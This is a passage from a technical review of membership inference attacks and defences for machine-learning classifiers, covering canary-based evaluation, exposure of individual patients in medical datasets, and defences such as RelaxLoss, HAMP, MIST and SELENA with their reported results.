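Mislabelled records make good canaries only if the defence learns from labels, which self-supervised learning mostly does not. Although self-supervised learning isn't designed to prevent membership inference, Aerni and colleagues included it because its unusual training can make a standard test's results misleading.

The training has two stages. The first trains an encoder, a network that turns each picture into a list of numbers, on pictures without labels. The two methods tested, SimCLR and MoCo, make random changes to each picture, such as cropping it. They train the encoder to give similar numbers to two altered copies of the same picture and different numbers to copies of different pictures. The second stage keeps the encoder fixed and trains a linear classifier to predict labels from the encoder's output.

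LiRA normally uses the model's confidence in the true label. In this case only the final layer has learned from labels, so most of the memorisation is probably elsewhere. Aerni and colleagues therefore built an attack around the encoder's own training objective:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of the target picture.
2. Pass both through the encoder and compute the cosine similarity ρ of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
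3. Convert this to log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
4. Repeat six times, take the average, and use it as the score in LiRA.

The encoder should give more similar results for the two copies if it was trained on the picture. An attacker without access to the encoder can run the same attack on the classifier's outputs, but less successfully.

Aerni and colleagues also had to replace the mislabelled canaries with out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the rest of the data. The encoder is trained without labels, so a wrong label cannot make an image easier to identify through it. The classifier did not memorise the wrong labels either. It predicted them for only 1.3% of the mislabelled training images, compared with 10% for random guessing. For the new canaries, they shrank 500 ImageNet images to the size of CIFAR-10 images, each from a different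 class so that they would have little in common.

| Attack and images | SimCLR, TPR at 0.1% FPR | MoCo, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LiRA, ordinary images | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Adapted attack on the classifier's outputs, ordinary images | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Adapted attack on the encoder, ordinary images | about 18% | 23.6% |
| Adapted attack on the encoder, out-of-distribution images | 40.6% | 65.0% |

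(The 18% is calculated from the ratios that Aerni and colleagues report.) Attacking the encoder tripled the leakage for SimCLR and increased it more than elevenfold for MoCo. MoCo looked more private than SimCLR under the standard test but leaked more under the adapted attack.

The two bottom rows apply only to an attacker who has the encoder, for instance because the developer has published it. The last row may also overstate the risk to real CIFAR-10 images, because a shrunken ImageNet picture could be more unusual than anything in the original dataset. But the attack does not use the half of the training objective that pushes different pictures apart, so a better attack may exist.

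### From photographs to patients

Aerni and colleagues ran all their experiments on CIFAR-10 to limit the computation required. They argue that one standard dataset is enough to reveal flaws in the usual tests. This is reasonable, since a single clear counterexample shows that a test can be misleading. However, their results don't show how uneven the risk is across records in more sensitive data.

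Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured it for patients. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records, and trained 200 models on each. Every model used a random half of the patients. For each record they fitted two bell curves to the models' confidence scores, as in LiRA. The AUC for that record is then

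AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the curve for models trained with the record (in) or without it (out), and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The result is the probability that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A patient's risk is the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record is enough to identify the patient.

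In every dataset, a few patients had an AUC close to 1, even though the figure for the dataset as a whole was close to guessing. The number of such patients grew quickly with the size of the model. For pictures of skin conditions, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. With larger networks, the share rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, and finally 1 in 10. (This dataset has no patient identifiers, so Knolle and colleagues counted each picture as a separate patient.)

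Small groups of patients were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were about 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset, even though the models predicted only breast density and were not given the tumour findings. In the emergency-department data, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed records as in the whole dataset. An average over all patients can therefore hide the risk to people whose membership is especially sensitive.

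Other researchers now use canaries in the same way. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* follows the protocol closely, with 500 mislabelled canaries and 64 models on each of three datasets. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies the idea to unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. It tests 500 vulnerable records, half of them unlearned and half never used in training, and finds that attacks designed for the average record seriously underestimate how much influence remains. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025), from a project developing a defence, also accepts the criticism of earlier tests.

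### What changes between training runs

Every model's training data includes the same 49,500 images, so the attacker's shadow models have almost the same training data as the target. Few real attackers know this much. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) argues that connecting attack success to a formal guarantee requires an even stronger assumption, that the attacker knows every record except one. But supporters of empirical defences usually justify them by appealing to realistic attackers.

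Aerni and colleagues checked how much the fixed images help the attacker. They ran LiRA on small sets of CIFAR-10 images, first redrawing the rest of the training data for every model and then keeping it fixed. Fixing it raised the true positive rate slightly, but much less than a better attack or better canaries did. When they included all 49,500 other images, as in the main experiments, the leakage was the same or lower. They expect models trained on only half the data to memorise more, which would offset some of the attacker's advantage.

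This check is reassuring about LiRA, but another attack might make better use of the extra knowledge. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) designed one for an attacker who knows the whole training set except whether it includes the target record. When they tested it on models trained on that dataset, it raised the average AUC from 0.601 to 0.792.

Guépin and colleagues also object to redrawing the training data. A record may be an outlier in one sample and ordinary in another, so a test over many samples averages its risk. They propose keeping the dataset fixed, apart from the target record, and changing only the random starting weights. Half of the models train on the full dataset, and the other half on a copy with another record in place of the target.

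A record counted as high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8. On CIFAR-10, 40% of the records that were high-risk in the fixed dataset looked low-risk when the data was redrawn. On Adult, the census dataset, all of the high-risk records did. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because records selected for a high score in one noisy test will tend to score lower in another.

Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, raise nearly the opposite concern. They agree that evaluations should focus on the most exposed records, but want to know the risk over all the datasets that a developer might have collected. Evaluators usually draw every training set from the same limited pool, so the sets overlap and the models vary too little. If each set contains N of the N₊ records in the pool, the variance due to the choice of data shrinks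 by a factor of about

1 − N/N₊

Using half of the pool halves the variance, so the gap between the two bell curves, relative to their width, looks 1.41 times as large as it should. Jälkö and colleagues confirmed on medical images and census records that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be with fresh data.

The 20,000-model measurement also used random halves of one pool, so it is probably too high in this sense. A rough correction is possible if both bell curves have the same width and all the variation comes from the choice of data. A TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1% means the curves are 6.2 standard deviations apart. Dividing by 1.41 gives 4.4, which corresponds to a TPR of about 90% at the same FPR. The most exposed image would still be far easier to identify than the average one.

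Whether to make this correction depends on the test's purpose. A hospital about to release a model needs to know the risk to the patients in its actual dataset, so it has good reason to keep the data fixed. A researcher comparing training methods may care more about the risk across many possible datasets. The canary tests are closer to the hospital's case because 99% of the images never change.

Jälkö and colleagues found that when evaluators pool scores, a single threshold may give an overall false-positive rate of 0.1% while producing far more false positives for some records than for others. They rescale each record's scores by the mean and spread of its scores under models trained without it, so that the false-positive rate is about the same for every record. Without this step, pooling overstated the average leakage in their experiments. The canary protocol also pools scores, although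 canaries of the same kind may differ less from one another than ordinary records do.

Comparing models with and without a record is also misleading if the dataset contains very similar records. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) distinguishes between removing a record while its near-duplicates remain and removing them all. Knolle and colleagues had this problem in their first experiments, which sampled individual records at random instead of patients. A patient's other scans often remained in the training data, so models trained without one scan still learned much the same thing, and the experiments underestimated the patient's risk.

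### Finding good canaries

There is no systematic way to find the best canaries for a given defence. Aerni and colleagues chose theirs by studying how each defence works and guessing where it would fail. A successful attack on realistic canaries is strong evidence of leakage, but an attack may fail only because the evaluator chose the wrong canaries. For example, Aerni and colleagues would have missed most of the leakage from self-supervised learning if they had tested it only with mislabelled images.

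*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) presents IBIS, an algorithm that designs the canaries. IBIS starts from records that strongly influence the model and adjusts them so that each is easy to detect but has little effect on the others. To keep them from interfering, it pushes the model's internal representations of the canaries to be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The method is intended for audits that train only one model, where many canaries must share the same training run.

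Optimisation does not always help, however. *Curation Leaks* (2026) studies attacks on data curation, in which private data guides the choice of other records for training. The attacks reliably detected canaries when the selection was based on image similarity. Canaries helped only slightly with TRAK, which uses gradients to estimate how training records influence a model. TRAK compresses each record's gradient and averages it with all the others, so a single canary has little effect on the result.

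### Average or worst case

Even a perfect measurement of leakage for the most exposed record would not settle how much protection a model needs. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that membership inference attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. It warns that developers who use these attacks to measure privacy may overestimate the risk and give up accuracy for defences they don't need. Focusing on the worst case makes this more likely, especially if the canaries are more unusual than any real record.

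*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) supports testing at the level of individuals, but notes that detecting membership is not always harmful. The danger is greater if the attacker needs only a few details about the patient. In Knolle and colleagues' tests on the emergency-department records, attacks were less successful overall when the attacker knew only basic information such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, but some patients remained highly exposed.

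Aerni and colleagues accept that a range of tests between the average case and a worst case, in which an adversary chooses all the data, is reasonable. They use a natural dataset and look for the records most at risk in it. The average is useful to a developer estimating how many people an attack would affect. But developers often present a defence as protecting everyone in the training data, and that claim should be tested on the most exposed people.

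## RelaxLoss and HAMP: training models to be less confident

Most attacks exploit a model's unusual confidence about its training records. Several defences therefore train the model to be less confident. Unlike adversarial regularisation, they do not need an attack model during training or a separate reference set.

### Label smoothing and entropy terms

Two simple methods of this kind were meant to improve accuracy rather than privacy. Label smoothing replaces the usual hard label, which gives the true class a probability of 1, with a softer one. With three classes, the label for a picture of a cat might become 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% frog. A confidence penalty keeps the hard label but rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely:

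loss = −log p_y − β · H(p)

Here p_y is the probability of the true label, H(p) is the entropy of the confidence vector, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Label smoothing can increase leakage. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2023) tested it on Texas100, the hospital data, with the amount of smoothing that gave the best accuracy. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed from 22.0 to 19.2 points, but the best attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR rose from 3.9% to 5.6%. A model can overfit to soft labels as well as hard ones. If it learns to return almost exactly 80%, 10% and 10% for its training records and something less regular for other records, an attacker can use the regular pattern to identify members.

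### How RelaxLoss works

Chen, Yu and Fritz (2022), in *RelaxLoss*, leave the labels alone and stop the loss from falling too far. The developer chooses a target loss α above zero. Training then handles each batch of records as follows:

1. Compute the average loss on the batch.
2. If it is at or above α, take an ordinary training step, which lowers the loss (gradient descent).
3. If it is below α, and this is an even-numbered pass over the data, take a step in the opposite direction, which raises the loss (gradient ascent).
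4. If it is below α in an odd-numbered pass, flatten the probabilities of the wrong labels. For each record, build a soft label that keeps the model's current probability for the true class and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Then take an ordinary step towards these soft labels.

Flattening is meant to protect accuracy. A model that gives the true label a probability of 0.45 will still classify the record correctly if the remaining 0.55 is spread over many classes, but not if another class gets more than 0.45.

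Suppose the target loss is 0.5 and there are three classes, with the true class listed first. The first batch has two records, and the model gives their true labels probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30. The losses are 0.51 and 1.20. Their average, 0.86, is above the target, so the model trains normally.

In the second batch, the model returns (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) for one record and (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) for the other, which it misclassifies. The losses are 0.05 and 0.80, so their average is 0.42, which is below the target even though the model still fits the second record badly. In an even pass, the ascent step lowers the score of each true label in proportion to one minus its probability, so it lowers the second record's score about eleven times as much as the first's (0.55 against 0.05). In an odd pass, the second record gets the soft label (0.45, 0.275, 0.275), which would make the true class the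 most likely one again.

On the CIFAR photographs, Chen and colleagues applied the flattening step only to records that the model got wrong. On the shopping and hospital data, they also capped the true label's target probability at 0.3.

### The argument about loss distributions

RelaxLoss is meant to make the losses of members and non-members overlap. Holding the average training loss at α brings it closer to the average for non-members. The ascent steps also spread the members' losses out. If a step changes each record's loss ℓ by Δℓ, the variance afterwards is

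Var(ℓ + Δℓ) = Var(ℓ) + Var(Δℓ) + 2 · Cov(ℓ, Δℓ)

An ascent step tends to raise the loss more for records whose loss is already high, as in the example, so the covariance is positive and the variance grows. The proof assumes that the gradients of the records in a batch have similar directions and equal size, which is only roughly true.

On a CIFAR-10 model, the AUC of a loss-threshold attack fell from 0.84 without the defence to 0.67 with α = 0.5 and 0.57 with α = 1. Across models trained with various defences, the attack AUC tended to be lower when the training losses had a larger variance (correlation −0.85).

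But the overlap is across all records taken together. Chen and colleagues start from a formula for the best possible attack, which allows a different loss threshold for each record. In their experiments they used one threshold for all records, because they expected record-specific thresholds to require more computation for little or no gain, but LiRA shows that the gain can be large.

### RelaxLoss against eight baselines

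Chen and colleagues compared RelaxLoss with MemGuard, adversarial regularisation, early stopping, dropout, label smoothing, the confidence penalty, self-distillation and DP-SGD. They tested seven models on five datasets. At the same test accuracy, RelaxLoss lowered the attack AUC by up to 26% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100 relative to early stopping, usually the best of the regularisation methods. RelaxLoss did not reduce test accuracy, which rose from 70.5% to 73.8% on one CIFAR-10 model and from 52.3% to 55.3% on Texas100, and stayed at 89.1% on Purchase100.

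They also tried adaptive attackers, who trained their shadow models with RelaxLoss and the same settings. The last column of this table gives the accuracy of the gap attack, calculated from the training and test accuracies of the defended models:

| Model | Best attack, no defence | Best non-adaptive attack, RelaxLoss | Best adaptive attack, RelaxLoss | Gap attack, RelaxLoss, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
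| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 87.3% | 50.0% | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 80.7% | 50.0% | 68.2% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 92.6% | 50.0% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 97.5% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 79.2% |
| CH-MNIST | 67.1% | 50.7% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Texas100 | 79.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Purchase100 | 65.7% | 50.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |

The non-adaptive attacks all scored well below the gap attack, so they did not use information available from the labels alone. Even the best adaptive attack did worse than the gap attack on three of the seven models. Chen and colleagues left out label-only attacks because they considered them strictly weaker than the ones they tested.

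The protection also depended heavily on the type of network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank by more than half for the ResNet models but hardly changed for the VGG models, and an adaptive attacker was still right 84.2% of the time against VGG on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues had chosen α to give the most privacy without losing test accuracy, which left VGG's training accuracy above 99%.

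### How HAMP works

HAMP, which Chen and Pattabiraman introduced in the same 2023 paper, combines two measures that apply during training with a third that changes the model's answers.

The training labels are much softer than in ordinary label smoothing. The true class gets probability p, and the other classes share the rest equally. The developer sets p by choosing an entropy threshold γ, and each label must have at least γ times the entropy of a uniform label. With ten classes and γ = 0.9, the true class gets about 0.35 and each of the others about 0.07.

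Training also includes an entropy term, like the one in the confidence penalty. The full loss is

KL(soft label, p) − α · H(p)

where KL measures how far the model's confidence vector p is from the soft label, and α sets the weight of the entropy term. On Purchase100, the average entropy of the undefended model's answers was 0.389 for members and 0.576 for non-members. With HAMP's training it was 4.485 and 4.490, close to the maximum of 4.605.

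At test time, HAMP discards the model's probabilities and keeps only the ranking of the labels from most to least likely. For each query it creates a random input, such as an image of random pixels, and runs the model on it. It then rearranges the resulting probabilities to match the label ranking for the real query. If the model returns (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) for the real input and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for the random one, the user receives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3).

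Unlike with DynaNoise, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a query and averaging the answers, because the returned values come from unrelated inputs. But the probabilities are also useless to honest users, who learn only the ranking of the labels from most to least likely.

HAMP's training should also reduce what predicted labels reveal about membership, by moving members closer to the decision boundary. On CIFAR-100, Chen and Pattabiraman found that a model without the defence correctly classified 64.4% of altered copies of members and 46.1% of altered copies of non-members, a difference of 18.3 points. Label-only attacks use this difference, which HAMP's training reduced to 8.8 points.

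### HAMP's original results

Chen and Pattabiraman tested HAMP on five datasets with nine attacks, including label-only attacks and a version of LiRA whose 128 shadow models used the defence. On average, HAMP reduced the best attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR from 13.5% to 0.8% and lowered test accuracy by 0.46 percentage points. MemGuard reduced the TPR only to 6.7%. Adversarial regularisation reduced it to 1.7% but lowered test accuracy by 7.5 points.

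They also tested the three measures separately on Purchase100:

| Measures used | Test accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 14.4% |
| Soft labels | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Entropy term | 81.1% | 3.4% |
| Random confidence values | 80.9% | 8.5% |
| Soft labels and entropy term | 81.2% | 1.9% |
| All three | 81.2% | 0.4% |

The training measures alone gave most of the protection on this dataset. Replacing the confidence values then cut the TPR from 1.9% to 0.4%. Because this step leaves the predicted labels unchanged, it is confidence masking, and some of the last improvement may disappear against an attacker who makes better use of the labels.

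In a harder test, the attacker could tamper with the training data. For each targeted CIFAR-10 image, the attacker added eight copies with a wrong label, so that the correctly labelled original became an outlier. This raised the TPR on the undefended model from 8.2% to 52.4%, while the TPR on the HAMP model was 0.34%.

### The 2024 re-test

Aerni and colleagues rebuilt both defences on CIFAR-10 and tuned them to maximise privacy while keeping test accuracy at 88% or more. They arrived at a target loss of 0.59 for RelaxLoss and an entropy threshold of 0.9997 for HAMP. That threshold produces training labels that give the true class a probability of about 0.11 and each of the other nine classes just under 0.10. A model can learn from these labels because the true class still has the highest probability.

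Ordinary LiRA against HAMP identified only 2.1% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Most of this apparent protection came from HAMP's random confidence values. When the attackers used the model's real probabilities instead, LiRA found roughly ten times as many members.

The attackers then ignored the probabilities and recorded only which of 18 shifted and mirrored copies of each image the model classified correctly. For each image, they used the shadow models to train a small classifier that predicts membership from these results. This attack found about 6% of members, almost three times as many as LiRA. Like LiRA, it adapts to each record, whereas the earlier attacks with altered copies trained a single classifier for all records.

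RelaxLoss returns the model's real probabilities, so Aerni and colleagues attacked it with ordinary LiRA. Finally, they measured leakage on canaries, in this case images with random wrong labels:

| Model | Test accuracy, ordinary images | LiRA on ordinary images, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Adapted attack on canaries, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
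| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |

(The adapted attack is the label-only one for HAMP and LiRA for the other two.)

The two defences appear to protect ordinary images equally well, but RelaxLoss leaks more than twice as much as HAMP on canaries. HAMP's measured leakage is probably too low. When Aerni and colleagues attacked the HAMP model's real probabilities, they identified more than twice as many canaries as with the label-only attack. They suspect that a label-only attack with more queries could do as well. Such an attack could also use the order of all ten labels, which HAMP reveals, rather than just the first label.

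The defended models were also about six points less accurate than the undefended one, although both original papers reported little or no loss. Part of the difference comes from the training recipes. Aerni and colleagues trained the undefended model on shifted and mirrored copies of the images, but left these out for the defended models, as in the original designs. They also tuned for privacy and accepted any accuracy above 88%.

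HAMP can look perfect in tests that don't use the predicted labels, as in Forough and Haddadi's 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10. HAMP randomises the confidence values, so attacks that rely on them will do little better than guessing, however much the labels reveal about membership.

### Why a mislabelled record stays exposed

RelaxLoss controls the average loss of a batch, which a single record barely affects. Suppose a picture of a frog is labelled "truck". A model that was not trained on it might give "truck" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. In a batch of 128, this adds 0.05 to the average. The batch can meet a target of 0.59 whether the frog's loss is 6.9 or 1.2, as long as the other losses shift slightly to compensate.

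LiRA uses the difference between those two values. Whenever the batch average is above the target, RelaxLoss trains normally, which pushes hardest to lower the loss on the records that the model fits worst. The frog's loss might fall from 6.9 to 1.2. The ascent steps raise it again, but not necessarily to the level it would have had if the frog had never been in the training data.

RelaxLoss spreads out the losses of different records, so a loss of 1.2 would not stand out among them. But LiRA compares the model's loss on the frog only with other models' losses on the same frog, so this spread does not hide the frog's membership.

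HAMP has a different weakness. Its soft label for the frog still gives "truck" the highest probability, at 0.11 against just under 0.10 for each other class. If the model learns this label, it predicts "truck" for a picture that any other model would call a frog. That prediction reveals membership, however low the reported confidence. To protect the frog, training would have to keep the model from learning the wrong label.

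### Convex-concave loss

In *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that RelaxLoss can make training unstable and reduce accuracy because it keeps switching between gradient descent and ascent. They change the loss function instead, aiming for the same wide spread of losses without ascent steps.

The usual loss, −log p_y, is a convex function of the true label's probability: its curve bends upwards. If the average probability is 1 − ε and its variance is σ², the average loss is at least

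ε + ½(σ² + ε²)

This lower bound falls when the variance does, so Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training favours equal confidence across records. For a concave function, whose curve bends downwards, the variance enters with a minus sign. They therefore mix the two:

loss = α · (−log p_y) + (1 − α) · (−p_y − ½p_y²)

In effect, this multiplies each record's ordinary training signal by α + (1 − α) · p_y(1 + p_y). At α = 0.5, the factor is 0.56 for a record with p_y = 0.1 and 1.36 for one with p_y = 0.9. This shifts weight from records the model fits poorly to those it already fits well. The shift could help protect a mislabelled record, because the model is less likely to memorise it.

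Liu and colleagues trained the attackers' shadow models with the defence. On CIFAR-10, the loss-threshold attack had an advantage over guessing of 18.4% against the defence (59.2% attack accuracy) and 29.7% against dropout (64.8%), the best alternative that did not lower test accuracy. This is a 38% reduction in risk. The paper calls it a 62% reduction, but 62% is the share that remained. They did not report LiRA or TPR at low FPR, and they describe the effect on label-only attacks as unexplored, although they tested two attacks that use rotated or shifted copies.

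There is also a problem with the theory. Liu and colleagues assume that losses follow bell curves and conclude that a wider curve for members reduces the attacker's advantage. By their own formula, this holds only if the attacker's threshold is above the members' average loss. Suppose non-members have an average loss of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and members have an average of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the standard deviation of the members' losses rises from 0.5 to 0.9:

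| False-positive rate | TPR, members' losses close together | TPR, members' losses spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 71% |
| 0.1% | almost 0% | 0.2% |

The wider spread hides members at a false-positive rate of 50% but exposes a few at 0.1%, because more of them now have a loss lower than almost any non-member's. Real losses can't be negative, so bell curves fit this extreme region poorly and the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the argument is no reason to expect a wider spread to protect the people an attacker can identify with few mistakes.

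### MIST

Li, Li and Ribeiro (2023), in *MIST*, start from the observation that most records hardly need protection, because the model's loss on them is low whether or not it trained on them. They therefore try to hold back only on records whose confidence depends on membership. Each pass over the training data has four steps:

1. Divide the training records into two to four groups, and make a copy of the current model for each group.
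2. Train each copy on its own group.
3. For each record, compare the confidence of the copy that trained on it with the average confidence of the other copies. Adjust the copy to reduce the difference.
4. Average the weights of all the copies to get the new model.

The penalty in step 3, which Li and colleagues call the cross-difference loss, is the sum of |p_own − p_others| over the records in a group. Both probabilities are for the record's given label. An easy photograph with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 adds 0.02. The frog labelled "truck" might have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, which would add 0.60 and pull the copy back towards what it would have predicted without the frog.

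The comparison is imperfect because all the copies start from the same averaged model, which after the first pass has already trained on every record. The other copies are then also influenced by the frog, so the penalty mainly applies to what the model has learned about it in the current pass.

Li and colleagues tested MIST against LiRA and a stronger related attack that searches for altered versions of a record that reveal the most about its membership. The attacks used 100 shadow models trained with MIST. On the image models, they combined MIST with mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures. The best attack's average TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 12.8% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 36.9% to 3.0% on CIFAR-100, while test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training took about 1.8 times as long as normal.

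They also looked at the 1,000 records that LiRA had found most exposed on undefended models, out of 20,000. For HAMP they used only the training measures:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, TPR at 1% FPR | CIFAR-100, TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy on these records when trained on them (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 73.9% | 100%, 100% |
| HAMP, training measures only | 16.2% | 41.5% | 51%, 30% |
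| MIST with mixup | 13.2% | 16.1% | 41%, 13% |

MIST did best on both datasets, but an attacker could still identify these records at 13 to 16 times the rate of guessing. The result is an average over 1,000 records, so a few of them may be much more exposed than the rest. The last column shows that MIST protects the exposed records by keeping the model from learning much from them. On CIFAR-100, the model classified only 13% of them correctly although it had trained on them, compared with 8% when Li and colleagues removed them from the training data. Learning almost nothing from a mislabelled picture is no loss, but the same would apply to the record of a patient with a rare but correctly labelled condition.

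Li and colleagues tested deleting these records, which would lose little if the model learns so little from them, and found that it did not help. After they removed the 1,000 most exposed records from CIFAR-100, the attack's TPR at 1% FPR across the whole dataset was 26.5%, compared with 25.7% before. Other records had become the outliers. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern and compared it to peeling an onion.

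The tests provide less evidence about how well MIST resists label-only attacks. Li and colleagues used an attack that measures each record's distance from the decision boundary and applies the same threshold to all records. MIST reduced the attack's AUC from 0.83 to 0.54 on CIFAR-100. But even without a defence, the attack identified only about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so we can't tell from this result whether MIST protects the most exposed members. The attack on HAMP, which uses a separate classifier for each image, would be a more demanding test, especially on mislabelled canaries.

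## SELENA and synthetic data: training a second model to hide the first one's data

SELENA keeps its models separate, whereas MIST's copies, after the first pass over the data, all start from a model that has already trained on every record. Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, train a group of models on overlapping parts of the data. For each record, the models that did not train on it supply a label, and the released model learns from these labels instead of the true ones. The released model should therefore behave much the same on its training records as on records it has never seen.

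### How SELENA relabels its training data

The first stage, called Split-AI, trains K sub-models, and the second distils them into one model:

1. For each training record, choose L of the K sub-models at random and leave the record out of their training data.
2. Train each sub-model on the records that remain for it, using the true labels.
3. For each training record, average the confidence vectors of the L sub-models that did not train on it.
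4. Train a new model on the same records, with these averages as the labels. Release only this model, and delete the sub-models and the averages.

Tang and colleagues use K = 25 and L = 10, so each sub-model trains on about 60% of the records. Their illustration has five sub-models, with two held out for each record:

| Record | Sub-models that train on it | Sub-models that label it |
|---|---|---|
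| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| C | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |

Suppose there are three classes and A belongs to the first. Sub-models 1, 2 and 3 were trained on A and might give the first class a probability of 0.99. Sub-models 4 and 5 were not trained on A and might return (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). A's new label is the average of these two vectors, (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). The released model learns to give A's correct class a probability of about 0.60, roughly what an ordinary model would give the correct class of a similar record outside its training data.

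If the sub-models that weren't trained on a record get it wrong, the released model learns their wrong answer. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, SELENA's accuracy on its own training records was 82.7%, compared with almost 100% for an undefended model.

The number of held-out sub-models, L, controls the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. When Tang and colleagues raised L from 5 to 15 on Purchase100, with K fixed at 25, the best single-query attack fell from 55.7% to 51.6% accuracy. Test accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.3%, because each sub-model had fewer records to learn from.

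### The theorem and its limits

The Split-AI ensemble could also answer users' queries directly. For a training record, it would use the sub-models that weren't trained on that record. For any other record, it would pick a training record at random and use the sub-models that weren't trained on the one it picked.

Tang and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees this ensemble's answer for one record will guess correctly whether it was a member exactly 50% of the time, whatever attack they use. The theorem assumes that the attacker chooses 2n records, the defender draws n of them at random as training data, and the record in question is one of the 2n.

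If the queried record is a member, the answer comes from L sub-models trained on random subsets of the other n − 1 members. If it is a non-member, the answer comes from L sub-models that all left out some randomly chosen member, so they also trained on random subsets of n − 1 records, none of which is the queried record. The two answers have the same distribution, so an attacker cannot infer membership from them. This holds for every record, however unusual, even if the attacker chooses which one to query.

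But it covers only one query, and only for the exact record. Suppose an attacker changes a single feature of A. Split-AI no longer recognises it as a training record, so it picks another record's sub-models at random. If it picks C's, sub-models 1 and 2 will answer, and both trained on A. Tang and colleagues tried this attack on the ensemble and on the distilled model:

| Dataset | Ensemble, exact record | Ensemble, slightly altered record | Distilled model, exact record | Distilled model, slightly altered record |
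|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 50.3% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Texas100 | 50.7% | 64.1% | 54.8% | 53.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.8% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 55.0% |

An attacker could also send the same record twice, because the ensemble always gives the same answer for a member but usually changes its answer for a non-member. The ensemble is slow as well, because it searches the training data and runs ten models for every query.

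Tang and colleagues added the distillation stage to solve these problems. It queries the ensemble once on each exact training record. Attackers can query only the resulting model, which always gives the same answer to the same query. Altering a record no longer helps attackers, as the last two columns show.

The distilled model has a weaker guarantee than the ensemble. An attacker who makes one direct query is right with a probability of at most

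0.5 + α + β

where α and β measure how faithfully the distilled model copies the ensemble. For all but a share β of the records, the distributions of the two models' outputs may differ by at most α. (The measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) If both numbers were 0.02, the limit would be 54%.

This limit applies to the average over all records. With 50,000 records, a β of 0.0001 would raise the limit by only 0.01 percentage points, but five records could be completely exposed.

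### SELENA's original results

Tang and colleagues compared SELENA with MemGuard and adversarial regularisation. Their attacks included thresholds on confidence scores, label-only attacks and an adaptive attack on SELENA. The adaptive attacker knows half the training data and uses it to build another Split-AI ensemble. This ensemble estimates the labels SELENA would have given other records, and the attacker compares these estimates with the released model's answers.

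| Dataset | Test accuracy, no defence and SELENA | Best attack, no defence | Best attack, MemGuard | Best attack, adversarial regularisation | Best attack, SELENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 83.2%, 79.3% | 67.3% | 65.8% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Texas100 | 52.3%, 52.6% | 66.0% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0%, 74.6% | 74.8% | 69.9% | 59.0% | 58.3% |

SELENA lost at most 3.9 percentage points of test accuracy and had the lowest attack accuracy on every dataset. The adaptive attack mattered most on CIFAR-100, where the other attacks reached only 55.1% accuracy.

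SELENA also did better than early stopping, which adversarial regularisation had not done. When an undefended CIFAR-100 model was trained just long enough to match SELENA's test accuracy, the best attack on it was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best attack on SELENA. On Texas100 the figures were 66.0% and 55.1%.

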